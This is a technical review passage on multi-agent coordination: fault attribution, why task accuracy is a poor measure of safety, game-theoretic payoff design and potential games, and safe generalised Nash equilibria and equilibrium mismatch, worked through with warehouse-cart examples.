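REPA can also help find the source of a fault. An agent may perform badly because its own instructions are missing or because an earlier agent misled it. To separate these causes, REPA subtracts the decline predicted from upstream agents from each agent's total decline, then selects the agent with the largest remainder. In tests with one agent disabled, it found the right agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for choosing the agent whose behaviour had changed most. In a separate experiment, restoring the instructions of one agent chosen by REPA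 raised accuracy from 17% to 31%, close to the 32% of an undamaged team.

### Task accuracy and safety

All these experiments mainly measure whether a team produces correct or uncorrupted work. If the result is a command, such as Go or Wait, a wrong answer can be an unsafe action, so accuracy partly reflects safety. In most of the benchmarks, however, a failure means an uncrafted item, a wrong answer or an unfixed software bug. Kim, Gu and colleagues' success rates do not separate harmless failures from dangerous ones.

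Suppose one team completes 90 of 100 warehouse jobs and safely refuses the other ten. Another completes 97 but sends two carts into the same crossing in the other three. The second team completes more jobs but is much more dangerous. Measuring only task success would also hide the safety benefit of the guardrails that Xie and colleagues tested. They kept most errors out of the final result but produced little usable work, so they would look almost worthless by that measure.

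Final accuracy also doesn't distinguish a team that never accepted an error from one that accepted it and later corrected it, as Yu and colleagues point out. In a written report, the temporary error may only waste effort, but with carts, the correction helps only if it arrives before one of them has acted on the false message and entered the crossing.

Detecting rare harm requires much larger samples than these benchmarks provide. Even if a team took no dangerous action in 20 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%. A direct test of safety would introduce a fault at each agent in turn, including the orchestrator, and then in the information they share. It would record every joint action and count those that were unsafe at that moment, whether or not the team finished its task.

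## The case for treating coordination as a game

Cart B's exact position may not be enough to determine whether cart A should Go, because that also depends on what B does next. A game can describe players that already have aims or assign payoffs to machines that have none. An argument that supports one of these uses may not support the other.

### Given aims and assigned aims

Suppose a delivery robot from another company drives up to the crossing. Its payoffs depend on how that company built it. The designer of cart A can estimate those payoffs but can't change them. A game model of the encounter fails if the robot doesn't behave as predicted.

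Gopalakrishnan (2010), in *An Architectural View of Game Theoretic Control*, notes that engineers design their decision-makers, whereas economists must take theirs as given. If one engineer owns both carts, their payoffs are settings in software. These can't be true or false, but they are badly chosen if the carts that follow them end up doing the wrong thing. Marden and Shamma (2015), in *Game Theory and Distributed Control*, justify borrowing the theory on the grounds that the overall result in an engineered network, as in a society, depends on many separate decisions.

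The same mathematics can serve both purposes. Suppose ten vehicles each choose between two routes. The long route always takes 10 minutes, and the short route takes *k* minutes when *k* vehicles use it. If nine vehicles take the short route, no vehicle can save time by switching, and the total travel time is 9 × 9 + 10 = 91 minutes. An even split would reduce the total to 5 × 5 + 5 × 10 = 75 minutes.

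A toll can close this gap. Shamma (2009), in *Game Theoretic Learning for Networked Control Systems*, charges each of the *k* vehicles on a route

(*k* − 1) × (*c*(*k*) − *c*(*k* − 1)),

where *c*(*k*) is the travel time with *k* vehicles. This is the delay that one vehicle causes to the others. On the short route it comes to *k* − 1 minutes. Each of five vehicles there bears 5 + 4 = 9 minutes, and a sixth would bear 6 + 5 = 11, more than the 10 minutes on the long route. The vehicles therefore split evenly.

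For private cars, the city has to collect the toll and work out what a minute is worth to each driver, whereas for warehouse carts the toll is one more term in their payoff function.

### The argument and its first two premises

The case for treating coordination as a game rests on five premises:

1. Each controller's best action depends on what the others do.
2. No centre can compute and enforce the joint action.
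3. The payoffs are known, or a designer can assign them.
4. Controllers that adapt to one another settle at an equilibrium.
5. That equilibrium is acceptable.

Designers can often remove the dependence between controllers, for example by giving A a fixed right of way. Interdependence is therefore a reason to treat coordination as a game only where no such rule exists or where the rule is too restrictive. Some of the tasks that Adalat and colleagues tested had no safe local permissions without promises, and at a crowded crossing a fixed right of way excludes most of the safe joint actions.

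Some systems cannot rely on a central controller. *Tractable mechanisms for computing near-optimal utility functions* (2021) gives a clear example in the Blackjack satellite programme, whose satellites cannot depend on ground control because their links to it are slow and unreliable. A warehouse computer with a good connection to every cart can issue (Go, Wait) directly, so there is no need to treat coordination as a game.

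A sharper objection is that anyone who assigns payoffs to every cart is already a centre and could program the joint plan instead. But the designer works in advance and can't list every situation the carts will meet. A payoff function lets the carts evaluate joint actions that nobody considered beforehand. So when one organisation owns every machine, the case for treating coordination as a game needs only the narrower premise that no centre can decide quickly enough while the system is running. When the machines have different owners, the obstacle is that no centre has authority over all of them, which a faster computer wouldn't change.

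### Choosing the payoffs

When someone else sets another agent's aims, the assumption that its payoffs are known is often the weakest part of the case for treating coordination as a game. The designer of cart A can observe the delivery robot's actions but not its payoffs. A robot that has always waited at crossings may place a high priority on avoiding collisions, or it may just never have carried an urgent parcel. Both explanations fit its record, but if the second is right, the robot may not wait when it does carry one.

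Assigned payoffs avoid this guesswork, though some obvious choices work badly. Shamma gives an example with two sectors, worth 3 and 2, and two sensors, a good one that detects an event with probability 0.9 and a poor one that detects it with probability 0.1. The best arrangement puts the good sensor in the more valuable sector and the poor one in the other, which gives an expected value of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9.

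| Each sensor's payoff | Result | Expected value for the team |
|---|---|---|
| An equal share of the value detected in its sector | The sensors never settle | Keeps changing |
| The value it would detect alone in its sector | Both choose the more valuable sector | 2.73 |
| The value it adds to the team's total | Good sensor in the more valuable sector, poor sensor in the other | 2.90 |

With equal shares, the poor sensor gets 0.2 alone in the less valuable sector but 1.37 beside the good sensor in the more valuable one, so it moves there. This lowers the good sensor's payoff to 1.37, so the good sensor moves to the other sector, where it gets 1.8. The poor sensor then follows it, and the cycle repeats forever.

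The last row uses the marginal contribution. If *W*(*a*) is the team's payoff for the joint action *a*, then controller *i* receives

*u*ᵢ(*a*) = *W*(*a*) − *W*(*a* without *i*).

The poor sensor adds 0.2 in the less valuable sector but only 0.03 beside the good sensor, so it stays where it adds more. Wolpert and Tumer proposed this design in 1999 under the name "wonderful life utility", according to Gopalakrishnan.

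At the crossing, suppose cart A carries the more urgent order. The team earns 3 if only A crosses, 2 if only B crosses, 0 if both Wait, and −100 if they collide.

| Joint action | Team payoff | A's marginal contribution | B's marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Go, Wait) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| (Wait, Go) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (Wait, Wait) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (Go, Go) | −100 | −102 | −103 |

B's contribution to a collision is −103 because the team would have earned 3 if B had not been there.

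The designer could instead give both carts the team payoff, which is simpler and produces the same incentives, but Shamma points out that each controller then needs information about the whole system. With 100 carts, A's payoff would depend on events at crossings far away. If A's payoff is its marginal contribution, those events cancel out because they are the same whether or not A is present. Gopalakrishnan applies this to battery-powered sensors that choose their own position, range and power. Each sensor needs information only from sensors whose areas overlap its own, and these are normally within radio range.

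A payoff design is *budget-balanced* if the individual payoffs always add up to the team's total. Marginal contributions are not budget-balanced, because in a collision they sum to −205 while the team's payoff is −100. *Overcoming limitations of game-theoretic distributed control* (2009) proves that no budget-balanced design can also guarantee that the best joint action is an equilibrium. A design can have both properties if payoffs may also depend on an added state variable. The conflict between the two properties matters when people divide real money, but a cart's payoff is only a number in its software, so the payoffs don't have to add up to the team's total.

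A more serious limit is the information available to each controller. Li and Marden (2011), in *Decoupling Coupled Constraints Through Utility Design*, consider controllers that must all settle on the average of their starting values, when each payoff may depend only on the controller itself and its neighbours. Their argument applies, for example, to four carts in a line that start at 2, 1, 1 and 1, with an average of 1.25. If a fifth cart that also starts at 1 joins after the last cart, the average falls to 1.2, but every cart in the longer line has the same local view as some cart in the shorter one. So any local payoff function that makes "everyone chooses 1.25" an equilibrium for four carts also makes it an equilibrium for five, where it is wrong.

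Li and Marden's remedy is to let each cart keep a running estimate of the shared quantity, update it by exchanging messages with its neighbours, and include it in the payoff. This works for convex objectives with linear constraints. The designer must then protect these extra messages.

### Why adaptation settles, when it does

Controllers that keep improving their own payoffs don't always settle. *A Comprehensive Survey of Potential Game Approaches to Wireless Networks* (Yamamoto, 2015) gives an example with three radio links and two channels, where each link tries to minimise the interference it receives. At least two links must share a channel. Link 1 gets more interference from link 3 than from link 2, link 2 gets more from link 1 than from link 3, and link 3 gets more from link 2 than from link 1. Whichever two links share a channel, one of them can reduce its interference by switching,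 so the links never settle.

If links 1 and 2 share a channel, link 2 leaves to join link 3. Link 3 then leaves to join link 1, and link 1 leaves to join link 2. Links 1 and 2 now share the other channel, and after three more moves all three links are back on their original channels. No combination of channels is an equilibrium. Shamma notes that in other games learning can even become chaotic.

The cycle depends on interference being stronger in one direction than in the other. Write *I*₁₃ for the interference that link 1 receives from link 3, and so on. The example requires *I*₁₃ > *I*₁₂, *I*₂₁ > *I*₂₃ and *I*₃₂ > *I*₃₁. If interference were equal in both directions, these would chain together into

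*I*₁₃ > *I*₁₂ = *I*₂₁ > *I*₂₃ = *I*₃₂ > *I*₃₁ = *I*₁₃,

which is impossible. In the symmetric case, a link that reduces its own interference also reduces the total by the same amount, and the total can't keep falling forever.

An exact potential game generalises this property. It is a game with a single function *φ* of the joint action such that, whenever one player changes its action and the others don't, the change in that player's payoff equals the change in *φ*. In symbols,

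*u*ᵢ(*b*, *a*₋ᵢ) − *u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ) = *φ*(*b*, *a*₋ᵢ) − *φ*(*a*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ)

for every player *i*, every alternative action *b* and every combination *a*₋ᵢ of the other players' actions. The function *φ* is called the potential.

If each player has finitely many actions, improvements made one at a time must come to an end. The proof is short:

- A player moves only if the move raises its own payoff.
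- The potential rises by the same amount, so it rises with every move.
- The system therefore never returns to an earlier joint action.
- There are finitely many joint actions, so the moves must stop.
- They can stop only at a Nash equilibrium, since anywhere else some player could still improve.

Marginal contributions always produce a potential game. The term *W*(*a* without *i*) doesn't depend on what *i* does, so it cancels when *i* compares two of its own actions. The change in *i*'s payoff therefore equals the change in the team's payoff, *W*, which makes *W* the potential. In the table for the crossing, when B Waits, A gains 3 by changing from Wait to Go, and so does the team. When A Goes, B loses 103 by changing from Wait to Go, and the team's payoff also falls by 103, from 3 to −100.

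A potential can also measure something the designer doesn't want. The ten vehicles play a potential game even without tolls. The potential is the sum, over the routes, of the travel times with one vehicle, two vehicles and so on, up to the number using the route. The vehicles' moves reduce it from 65 for the even split to 55 with nine vehicles on the short route. They reliably settle, but their total travel time rises from 75 minutes to 91.

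*Game-Theoretic Learning in Distributed Control* (Marden and Shamma, 2017) stresses that potential games let engineers design a component's incentives separately from the rule by which it reacts to others. Gopalakrishnan compares this arrangement to an hourglass. On the internet, many kinds of applications and hardware work together because they all use one narrow protocol. Similarly, many payoff designs and learning rules work together because they all fit potential games. An engineer can therefore replace the learning rule without redesigning the payoffs.

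| Learning rule | What each controller must know | Long-run result in a potential game |
|---|---|---|
| Joint strategy fictitious play with inertia | What each of its actions would have earned in the past | Some equilibrium, with probability 1 |
| Log-linear learning | What each of its actions would earn now | Mostly joint actions with high potential |
| Trial and error | Only the payoffs it receives | An equilibrium most of the time, if experiments are rare |

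These guarantees concern where the controllers end up, but for two carts, what happens on the way may matter more. The proof above assumes that players move one at a time. If both carts are waiting and choose their best responses at the same tick, each chooses Go and they collide. At the next tick both choose Wait, and the cycle repeats.

*Inertia*, a chance of repeating the last action, eventually breaks this symmetry. Suppose each cart repeats its last action with probability ½ and otherwise makes its best response. Starting from (Wait, Wait), the next joint action is an equilibrium with probability ½, a collision with probability ¼ and another (Wait, Wait) with probability ¼. The carts are certain to settle into an equilibrium eventually, but they have a one in three chance of colliding first.

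Convergence to equilibrium is also a less compelling goal when the players have aims of their own. *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2006) describes a repeated game in which one player chooses Up or Down and the other chooses Left or Right. In any single round, Down earns the first player 1 more than Up, whatever the second player does. But if the first player keeps playing Down, the second learns to play Left, and they earn 2 and 1 respectively. If the first player keeps playing Up, the second learns to play Right, and they earn 3 and 2, even though (Up, Right) isn't an equilibrium of a single round. A player's actions change what the others learn, so the best response to their current behaviour can be a poor long-term choice.

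Shoham and colleagues warn against relying on equilibria by default in complex games, where no player can consider every strategy. They allow exceptions such as poker, where approximate equilibria have helped programmers build strong poker programs. An equilibrium is best treated as a hypothesis about how another company's robot will behave, which the designer still has to test.

### How bad an equilibrium can be

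The crossing has two equilibria. The team earns 3 at (Go, Wait) and 2 at (Wait, Go). Neither cart can improve on (Wait, Go) by changing only its own action, because A would cause a collision by going and B would leave the crossing unused by waiting.

The *price of anarchy* is the team's payoff at the worst equilibrium divided by the best achievable payoff, which is 2/3 for the crossing. The *price of stability* uses the best equilibrium instead, which gives 1 for the crossing. For a class of games, each is the lowest value that any game in the class can have. A price of anarchy of 1 means that every equilibrium achieves the best payoff. Some writers use the inverse ratio.

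One well-known bound applies to *submodular* payoffs, which have diminishing returns: a controller adds no more to a large team than to a small one. If each controller receives its marginal contribution, every equilibrium achieves at least half the best possible team payoff, according to Gopalakrishnan.

Suppose two carts scan shelves, and the team earns one point for each shelf that at least one cart scans. Cart A can scan the north aisle, with 11 shelves, or the south aisle, with 10. Cart B can scan the north aisle or a side bay with a single shelf. The best plan sends A south and B north, for a total of 21. But if A starts in the north aisle and B in the side bay, the total is 12, and neither cart can raise it by moving alone. A would add 10 instead of 11 by moving south, and B would add nothing instead of 1 by joining A. The team therefore stays at 57% of the best result.

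Any equilibrium scans at least half as many shelves as the best plan. If a cart switched from the equilibrium to its part of the best plan, it would pick up every shelf in that part that the equilibrium misses. It doesn't switch, so it must already be adding at least that many shelves. Summed over all the carts, the missed shelves number no more than the carts' combined contributions, which are no more than the shelves scanned at the equilibrium. The best plan scans at most those shelves plus the missed ones, and so at most twice as many as the equilibrium.

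Even a central computer can't always guarantee much more than half of the optimum. Problems like this one are NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Paccagnan notes that when each agent has its own list of options, the standard greedy method, which fixes one agent's choice at a time, also guarantees only half. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%. Paccagnan also uses a linear program to find the payoffs with the best price of anarchy, and the resulting guarantees match or exceed those of existing centralised methods.

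Limited information affects which payoffs are best. *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* (2025) considers agents that can observe only some of the others' choices, or none. For a family of covering problems with such "blind" agents, marginal contributions are the optimal payoffs.

All these bounds concern efficiency, so a designer can't read a price of anarchy of 0.9 as "90% safe". The ratio doesn't show whether the missing tenth is a slower delivery or a crash. The one-half bound also assumes that team payoffs are never negative, so it doesn't cover a game in which a collision counts as −100.

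### If the machines share one aim

Two carts with the same owner have no conflict of interest, so one might doubt that their coordination is a game. Shoham and colleagues argue that equilibrium analysis rarely has a role when local controllers share a common payoff, because "the agents have no freedom to deviate from the prescribed algorithm". A Nash equilibrium guards against players deviating for their own gain, which a programmed cart won't do. On this view, coordinating the carts is simply a distributed optimisation problem.

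Supporters of the approach concede much of this. In his 2009 talk, Shamma equated the design of such games with "distributed robust optimization". Paccagnan describes game theory here as a set of tools for deriving distributed algorithms with guarantees, rather than as a model of selfish agents. On this view, an equilibrium is just a point where the algorithm stops.

Some mathematical results also support the critics. Gopalakrishnan shows that two methods from other fields are game-theoretic methods under different names. Gibbs sampling, from physics, is equivalent to combining marginal contributions with log-linear learning. One approach to distributed constraint optimisation, in which each agent sets one variable of a shared problem, also assigns marginal contributions. Calling the controllers players therefore doesn't add a capability that other descriptions lack.

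The remaining practical argument is that games make it easier to build algorithms that still work when timing is poor or information is missing. Li and Marden give the example of a standard averaging method. Suppose cart A starts at 1 and cart B at 2, and at each tick both move a quarter of the way towards each other. They reach 1.25 and 1.75, the sum stays at 3, and they converge on the correct average of 1.5. If B misses the first update, the values are 1.25 and 2, the sum rises to 3.25, and the carts later converge on 1.625. The method works only while the sum is preserved, so one missed update makes the final answer permanently wrong.

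The designer of a game chooses the payoffs so that the correct answer is an equilibrium. A late or missed update may slow the carts down, but it doesn't change the equilibrium, and many learning rules will still converge to it. Li (2013), in *Distributed Optimization in Power Networks and General Multi-agent Systems*, claims that in many settings the resulting controllers tolerate unsynchronised clocks, delayed information and failed components.

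Cheng and Liu (2020), in *Optimization via game theoretic control*, go further and call the approach much more convenient than distributed optimisation, with fewer restrictions. They do not test the two side by side, and they acknowledge that an equilibrium may be only a local optimum, like (Wait, Go) at the crossing. Tolerance of failed components also needs careful treatment, because a component that stops is a much milder problem than one that acts on a corrupted payoff.

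The objection therefore refutes the idea that cooperating machines are really playing a game, but not the use of game theory to design them. When the machines share one aim, an engineer should choose game design if its learning rules suit the available information better than the alternatives do. When machines or people have separate aims, the game describes a conflict that exists whether or not the engineer models it as a game.

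### What a penalty does at the crossing

Simple improvement can leave the carts at (Wait, Go) forever. Log-linear learning avoids this by making occasional moves that lower the payoff. At each tick, the system picks one controller at random, and the others keep their actions. The chosen controller *i* selects action *b* with probability

exp(*βu*ᵢ(*b*, *a*₋ᵢ)) / Σ exp(*βu*ᵢ(*c*, *a*₋ᵢ)),

where the sum runs over all its available actions *c*. The number *β* sets how strongly payoffs guide the choice. At *β* = 0 the controller chooses at random, and as *β* grows it almost always picks its best response.

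In a potential game, the share of time that the system spends at each joint action *a* approaches

*μ*(*a*) = exp(*βφ*(*a*)) / Σ exp(*βφ*(*a*′)),

where the sum runs over all joint actions *a*′. Shamma outlines the proof. Take two joint actions, *a* and *a*′, that differ only in what controller *i* does. In the long run, moves from *a* to *a*′ occur in proportion to exp(*βφ*(*a*)) × exp(*βu*ᵢ(*a*′)), and moves back in proportion to exp(*βφ*(*a*′)) × exp(*βu*ᵢ(*a*)). The two are equal because *φ* and *u*ᵢ change by the same amount. Traffic between every pair of joint actions therefore balances, and the shares stay constant.

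At the crossing, the potential is the team payoff. With *β* = 1, the four weights are exp(3) ≈ 20.09, exp(2) ≈ 7.39, exp(0) = 1 and exp(−100) ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Dividing each weight by the sum of all four gives the middle column below.

| Joint action | *β* = 0.05 | *β* = 1 | *β* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Go, Wait) | 35.5% | 70.5% | 99.3% |
| (Wait, Go) | 33.8% | 25.9% | 0.7% |
| (Wait, Wait) | 30.5% | 3.5% | Practically zero |
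| (Go, Go) | 0.2% | Practically zero | Practically zero |

At *β* = 0.05 the carts collide on about one tick in 486. If each tick lasts a second and the carts could carry on after a collision, that is about seven collisions an hour. In a warehouse with 20 such crossings, carts would collide somewhere on about 4% of ticks. These collisions happen even though the payoffs are correct, both carts follow the rule exactly, and both equilibria are safe joint actions.

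Raising *β* makes collisions rarer, but it also slows learning. To get from (Wait, Go) to the better equilibrium without a collision, the carts must pass through (Wait, Wait), so B must first accept a payoff of 0 instead of 2. B does this about once in eight times the system picks it at *β* = 1, but only about once in 22,000 at *β* = 5. Although the long-run shares look excellent, the carts may take hours to approach them.

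A designer can also increase the penalty. At *β* = 0.05, changing it from −100 to −200 cuts the share of collisions from 0.2% to about 0.001%. In this model, a finite penalty can make collisions as rare as the designer likes but never impossible, because the exponential of any finite number is positive.

Removing the randomness from the learning rule doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose A always picks the action with the highest expected team payoff and believes that B will Go with probability *p*. Going is worth 3(1 − *p*) − 100*p* to the team, and waiting is worth 2*p*, so A chooses Go whenever *p* is below 3/105, or about 2.9%. Changing the penalty from −100 to −1,000 lowers the threshold to about 0.3%, which reduces the risk A accepts for a delivery but doesn't eliminate it.

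A penalty therefore discourages harm without forbidding it. To rule out (Go, Go) altogether, the designer has to remove Go from one cart's available actions before that cart compares payoffs.

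## When equilibrium play is safe and when it is not

A generalised Nash equilibrium is an equilibrium of a game in which one player's choice limits what the others may do. Safety is then a hard constraint that the players share, instead of a large negative payoff.

### Safety as a shared constraint

Let *X* be the set of joint actions that satisfy the constraint, and let *J*ᵢ be the cost to player *i*. A joint action *a* in *X* is a generalised Nash equilibrium if, for every player *i*,

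*J*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ) ≤ *J*ᵢ(*b*, *a*₋ᵢ) for every alternative *b* that keeps (*b*, *a*₋ᵢ) in *X*.

Meng, Li and Pavel (2026), in *Safe distributed generalized Nash equilibrium seeking via control barrier functions*, trace the generalized Nash equilibrium to the economist Gérard Debreu. The only difference from an ordinary Nash equilibrium is that a player compares its action only with alternatives that the others' actions allow.

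At the crossing, *X* contains the three safe joint actions. A can only Wait if B Goes, but can choose either action if B Waits. The equilibria are (Go, Wait) and (Wait, Go). The joint action (Wait, Wait) satisfies the constraint but isn't an equilibrium, because either cart would gain by going.

Every generalised equilibrium is therefore safe by definition if *X* describes the hazard correctly. But the definition applies only to a completed joint action. When both carts choose simultaneously, A's options depend on B's choice, which A hasn't seen, so the constraint can't stop A from going.

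A second example shows that a shared constraint can create many equilibria. Two carts charge from a circuit that can carry 20 amps. A cart that draws *x* amps has a cost of (*x* − 15)²/2, so the ideal draw for each is 15 amps. Every split that adds up to 20 and gives neither cart more than 15 is an equilibrium, from 5 and 15 to 15 and 5, because a cart drawing less than 15 amps can lower its cost only by drawing more, which would overload the circuit.

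Engineers often single out one of these, the variational equilibrium, at which every player would save the same amount per extra unit of the shared resource. A cart at *x* amps would save 15 − *x* per extra amp. At 15 and 5 amps the carts' savings are 0 and 10, but at 10 and 10 both are 5, so the even split is the variational equilibrium.

Interacting vehicles can also have many equilibria. *ALGAMES* (Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester, 2021) presented a program that computes generalised equilibria for interacting cars. In one three-car example with 17 active collision constraints, the researchers could shift the trajectories continuously from one equilibrium to another. The two main directions of change each favoured one car at the expense of others.

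### The path to the equilibrium

If carts compute an equilibrium in software before they act, the intermediate values do no harm. Those values matter for safety when they are real actions, such as the current each cart is drawing.

The usual way to find a generalised equilibrium is the primal-dual method. Each player lowers its own objective plus a penalty for using the shared resource, and the penalty rises only while the total is over the limit. Suppose both carts start at zero amps with a penalty of zero. With time in seconds, let each cart's current change at a rate of 15 minus its current minus the penalty, and let the penalty change at a rate equal to the total minus 20, without going below zero. The penalty stays at zero until the total passes 20 amps, so the total peaks at about 24.5 amps and stays over the limit for about 2.4 seconds. The carts settle at 10 amps each, which is safe,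 but the circuit breaker may have tripped before then.

Meng and colleagues' August 2026 method prevents this overshoot with a control barrier function, which limits how fast the carts may approach the constraint. In the example, the condition is

d(total)/d*t* ≤ *α*(20 − total).

With *α* = 1 per second, the total may rise by at most 2 amps a second when it stands at 18 amps. Under the primal-dual method it would be rising by 12 amps a second. The permitted rate falls to zero at 20 amps, so the total never exceeds that limit. The players set the price at each moment just high enough to satisfy the condition, instead of waiting for a violation. Each player solves a small optimisation problem with its own data and exchanges prices and a correction term with its neighbours, so no central computer is needed.

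In the basic version, each player knows every other player's action. In the second, each player knows only its neighbours' actions and estimates the rest by comparing estimates with those neighbours. The third covers players with momentum, which control the acceleration or a higher derivative of their action instead of changing the action directly.

Meng and colleagues prove that the players stay inside the constraint and converge to the variational equilibrium. The proof requires that:

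- the players start inside the constraint;
- the constraint is linear, and each player's cost is convex in its own action;
- the game is strongly monotone, which roughly means that the players' combined pull back towards the equilibrium grows with their distance from it;
- messages can travel in both directions between any two players, directly or through others;
- the players adjust continuously, not in separate ticks.

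The constraint holds for any positive *α*, but the convergence proof requires *α* to exceed a threshold (0.25 in the charging example).

In a simulation, four companies supplied three markets of limited capacity. The primal-dual method exceeded a capacity limit at the start, while the two barrier versions did not. Another comparison started the barrier method and an interior-point method, which adds a penalty that grows steeply near the limit, exactly at the equilibrium. The barrier method stayed there, while the interior-point method moved away because its penalty had shifted the target, and returned later.

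These results suit shared capacities such as current or bandwidth better than traffic. Two vehicles on an open floor can pass on the left or on the right but not in between, so their collision constraint isn't linear. Go and Wait are discrete choices, and the crossing has two equilibria, while the theorem assumes one. Meng and colleagues list nonlinear constraints and discrete time as open problems.

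The program by Le Cleac'h and colleagues handles nonlinear collision constraints but isn't guaranteed to find an equilibrium. It found a satisfactory solution in 99.5% of 1,000 simulated merges with three cars and random starting positions. In the typical failure, the program's initial guess had one car driving through another, and the program couldn't separate them. A car that plans this way needs a fallback for when the program fails.

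### Two safe equilibria, one collision

Suppose cart A computes the equilibrium (Go, Wait) and cart B computes (Wait, Go). Both calculations are correct and both equilibria are safe, but the carts have an equilibrium mismatch. A plays its part of the first equilibrium and B plays its part of the second, so both Go.

| A acts on | B acts on | Joint action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Go, Wait) | (Go, Wait) | (Go, Wait) | A crosses |
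| (Wait, Go) | (Wait, Go) | (Wait, Go) | B crosses |
| (Go, Wait) | (Wait, Go) | (Go, Go) | Collision |
| (Wait, Go) | (Go, Wait) | (Wait, Wait) | Neither crosses |

Making safety a hard constraint doesn't prevent this, because each cart checks the constraint against its own prediction of the other. The charging carts have the same problem. If each acts on the equilibrium that gives it 15 amps, together they draw 30 amps from a circuit that can carry 20.

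Carts can arrive at different equilibria because their owners rank the equilibria differently, or because their programs began searching from different guesses. Running the same software on every cart doesn't solve the problem. Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*, point out that two identical agents in a perfectly symmetrical situation will choose the same action, so at the crossing only (Go, Go) and (Wait, Wait) are possible. The paper cites reports of driverless cars from a single company blocking one another at narrow junctions and in parking lots.

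### Choosing at random

Randomness can break the symmetry. Suppose both carts receive the team payoff from earlier: 3 if only A crosses, 2 if only B crosses, 0 if both Wait and −100 if they collide. In a mixed equilibrium, each cart picks its action at random, with probabilities such that neither cart can gain by changing its own.

Let *p* be the probability that A Goes and *q* the probability that B Goes. A's two actions must earn the same on average:

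3(1 − *q*) − 100*q* = 2*q*, so *q* = 3/105.

B's two actions must also earn the same:

2(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 3*p*, so *p* = 2/105.

Both carts Go with probability 6/11,025, so they collide about once in 1,838 encounters. They both Wait about 95% of the time. The average payoff is 6/105, or about 0.06, compared with 3 at the best equilibrium. A carries the more urgent order but Goes less often than B, because A's probability depends on B's payoffs rather than A's own.

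The carts collide once in 1,838 encounters, but in most encounters neither cart moves. If they keep trying until at least one Goes, they collide about once in 87 crossings. Increasing the penalty to 1,000 reduces this to about once in 837, but the average payoff per attempt falls to 0.006. A hard constraint rules out this equilibrium, since two carts that choose independently and each sometimes Go will eventually Go together.

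A shared random signal works much better. If a traffic light picks (Go, Wait) or (Wait, Go) with equal probability, the carts never collide and earn 2.5 on average. Neither can gain by disobeying, because a green light for one always means a red light for the other. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. Unlike independent randomisation, it requires both carts to receive the signal and interpret it in the same way.

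### What happens in simulation

Le Cleac'h and colleagues tested mismatch in 2021 with two simulated cars merging from a ramp. Each car ran its own copy of the program, repeatedly planning its own path and predicting the other's as it drove. The researchers deliberately gave the copies very different initial guesses. In about a third of 100 random starts, the cars' first plans didn't match. In one case, each car planned to let the other go first.

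Most mismatches soon disappeared, and only 2 of the 100 remained. In the example where both cars planned to yield, they agreed after 0.2 seconds. The researchers suggest that one equilibrium can stop being feasible as the cars move, for example because reaching it would require braking too hard or leaving the road. In the 2 that remained, each car kept to its own plan. These figures are for disagreements between plans, not collisions.

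*Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues, November 2025) found that replanning didn't help. The method uses one search to build joint trajectories and a second to check that no robot could do better by changing only its own trajectory. When robots followed trajectories from different equilibria without replanning, they collided in most of the cases tested.

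The researchers then let each robot replan at every step from the latest positions, always choosing the equilibrium that was best for itself. The robots collided in almost all scenarios, including a three-lane merge and an overtaking manoeuvre with oncoming traffic. The mismatched plans worked about as well as a common one only in rare, simple cases, such as two cars starting far apart on a track. The paper gives no counts for either test, so it shows that mismatched plans can cause collisions but not how often they do.

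The two results are compatible. The cars in the 2021 test started from different guesses, but nothing in the set-up made each car keep choosing the equilibrium it preferred. Their program also tends to settle on the equilibrium closest to its starting point, which keeps a car from switching back and forth. In the 2025 test, each robot returned to its own preferred equilibrium at every step, so new information about positions did not settle which robot should yield. Replanning probably helps when the disagreement arises only from the calculation, and helps much less when the players want different outcomes.

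Engle and colleagues suggest that mismatch may also explain some accidents between human drivers, citing a US report in which misjudging another driver's path or speed contributed to at least 13% of crashes. That category also includes drivers who simply misjudged a distance, so the figure is weak evidence for mismatch.

### Getting onto the same equilibrium

The simplest remedy is for the players to agree beforehand how to rank the equilibria. Engle and colleagues' program picks the equilibrium that minimises a global cost, such as a weighted sum of the robots' own costs. At a simulated four-way junction, changing the weights changed which car crossed first. If both carts at the crossing rank equilibria by the team payoff, both select (Go, Wait).

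This works only if they also have the same information. Suppose the carts' orders are almost equally urgent, and each cart slightly underestimates the other's urgency. Each then calculates that it should go first. A shared ranking is least reliable when the alternatives are nearly tied. Breaking ties by fixed serial number doesn't help if neither cart calculates that there is a tie. Robots with different owners may also have a reason to ignore a ranking that favours someone else.

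A cart can infer the other's equilibrium from how it moves and switch to match. Le Cleac'h and colleagues recommend this for the mismatches that persist, and cite work by Peters and colleagues that does it with a particle filter. The filter keeps many guesses about what the other player is doing and gives more weight to those that match its observed motion.

Inference needs time and visible motion, so it comes too late if B has to enter the crossing before A can tell which equilibrium B is following. It can also fail if both carts do it. Suppose A is acting on (Go, Wait) and B on (Wait, Go), so both are rolling forward. If each detects the mismatch and switches to the other's equilibrium, both stop. If they then switch again, both go. Exactly one cart must switch, so they still need something to determine which one.

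**Communicating.** Messages can settle the choice directly, but they use time, energy or bandwidth. *When Should Agents Coordinate in Differentiable Sequential Decision Problems?* (Probine, Low and colleagues, 2026) studies when a team should send them. All the agents in its model share one cost function and know it exactly, and they are uncertain only about what the others will do.

In their example, two robots on a line want to be far apart but also want to save effort. If they move to positions *x* and *y*, the team's cost is

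0.5(*x*² + *y*²) + exp(−((*x* − *y*)/1.5)²).

If both robots stay at zero, the cost is 1. Neither can lower it by moving alone, because the effort adds more to the cost than the separation removes, so staying put is a Nash equilibrium. But if they move 0.57 in opposite directions, the cost falls to 0.886.

At zero, the cost function curves upwards along *x* and along *y*, and each robot checks only its own direction. The function curves downwards along the diagonal where the robots move apart, so the point is a saddle rather than a minimum. Probine and colleagues use this curvature test to identify equilibria that the team could improve on by deciding together, and then choose the time steps at which joint decisions are worthwhile.

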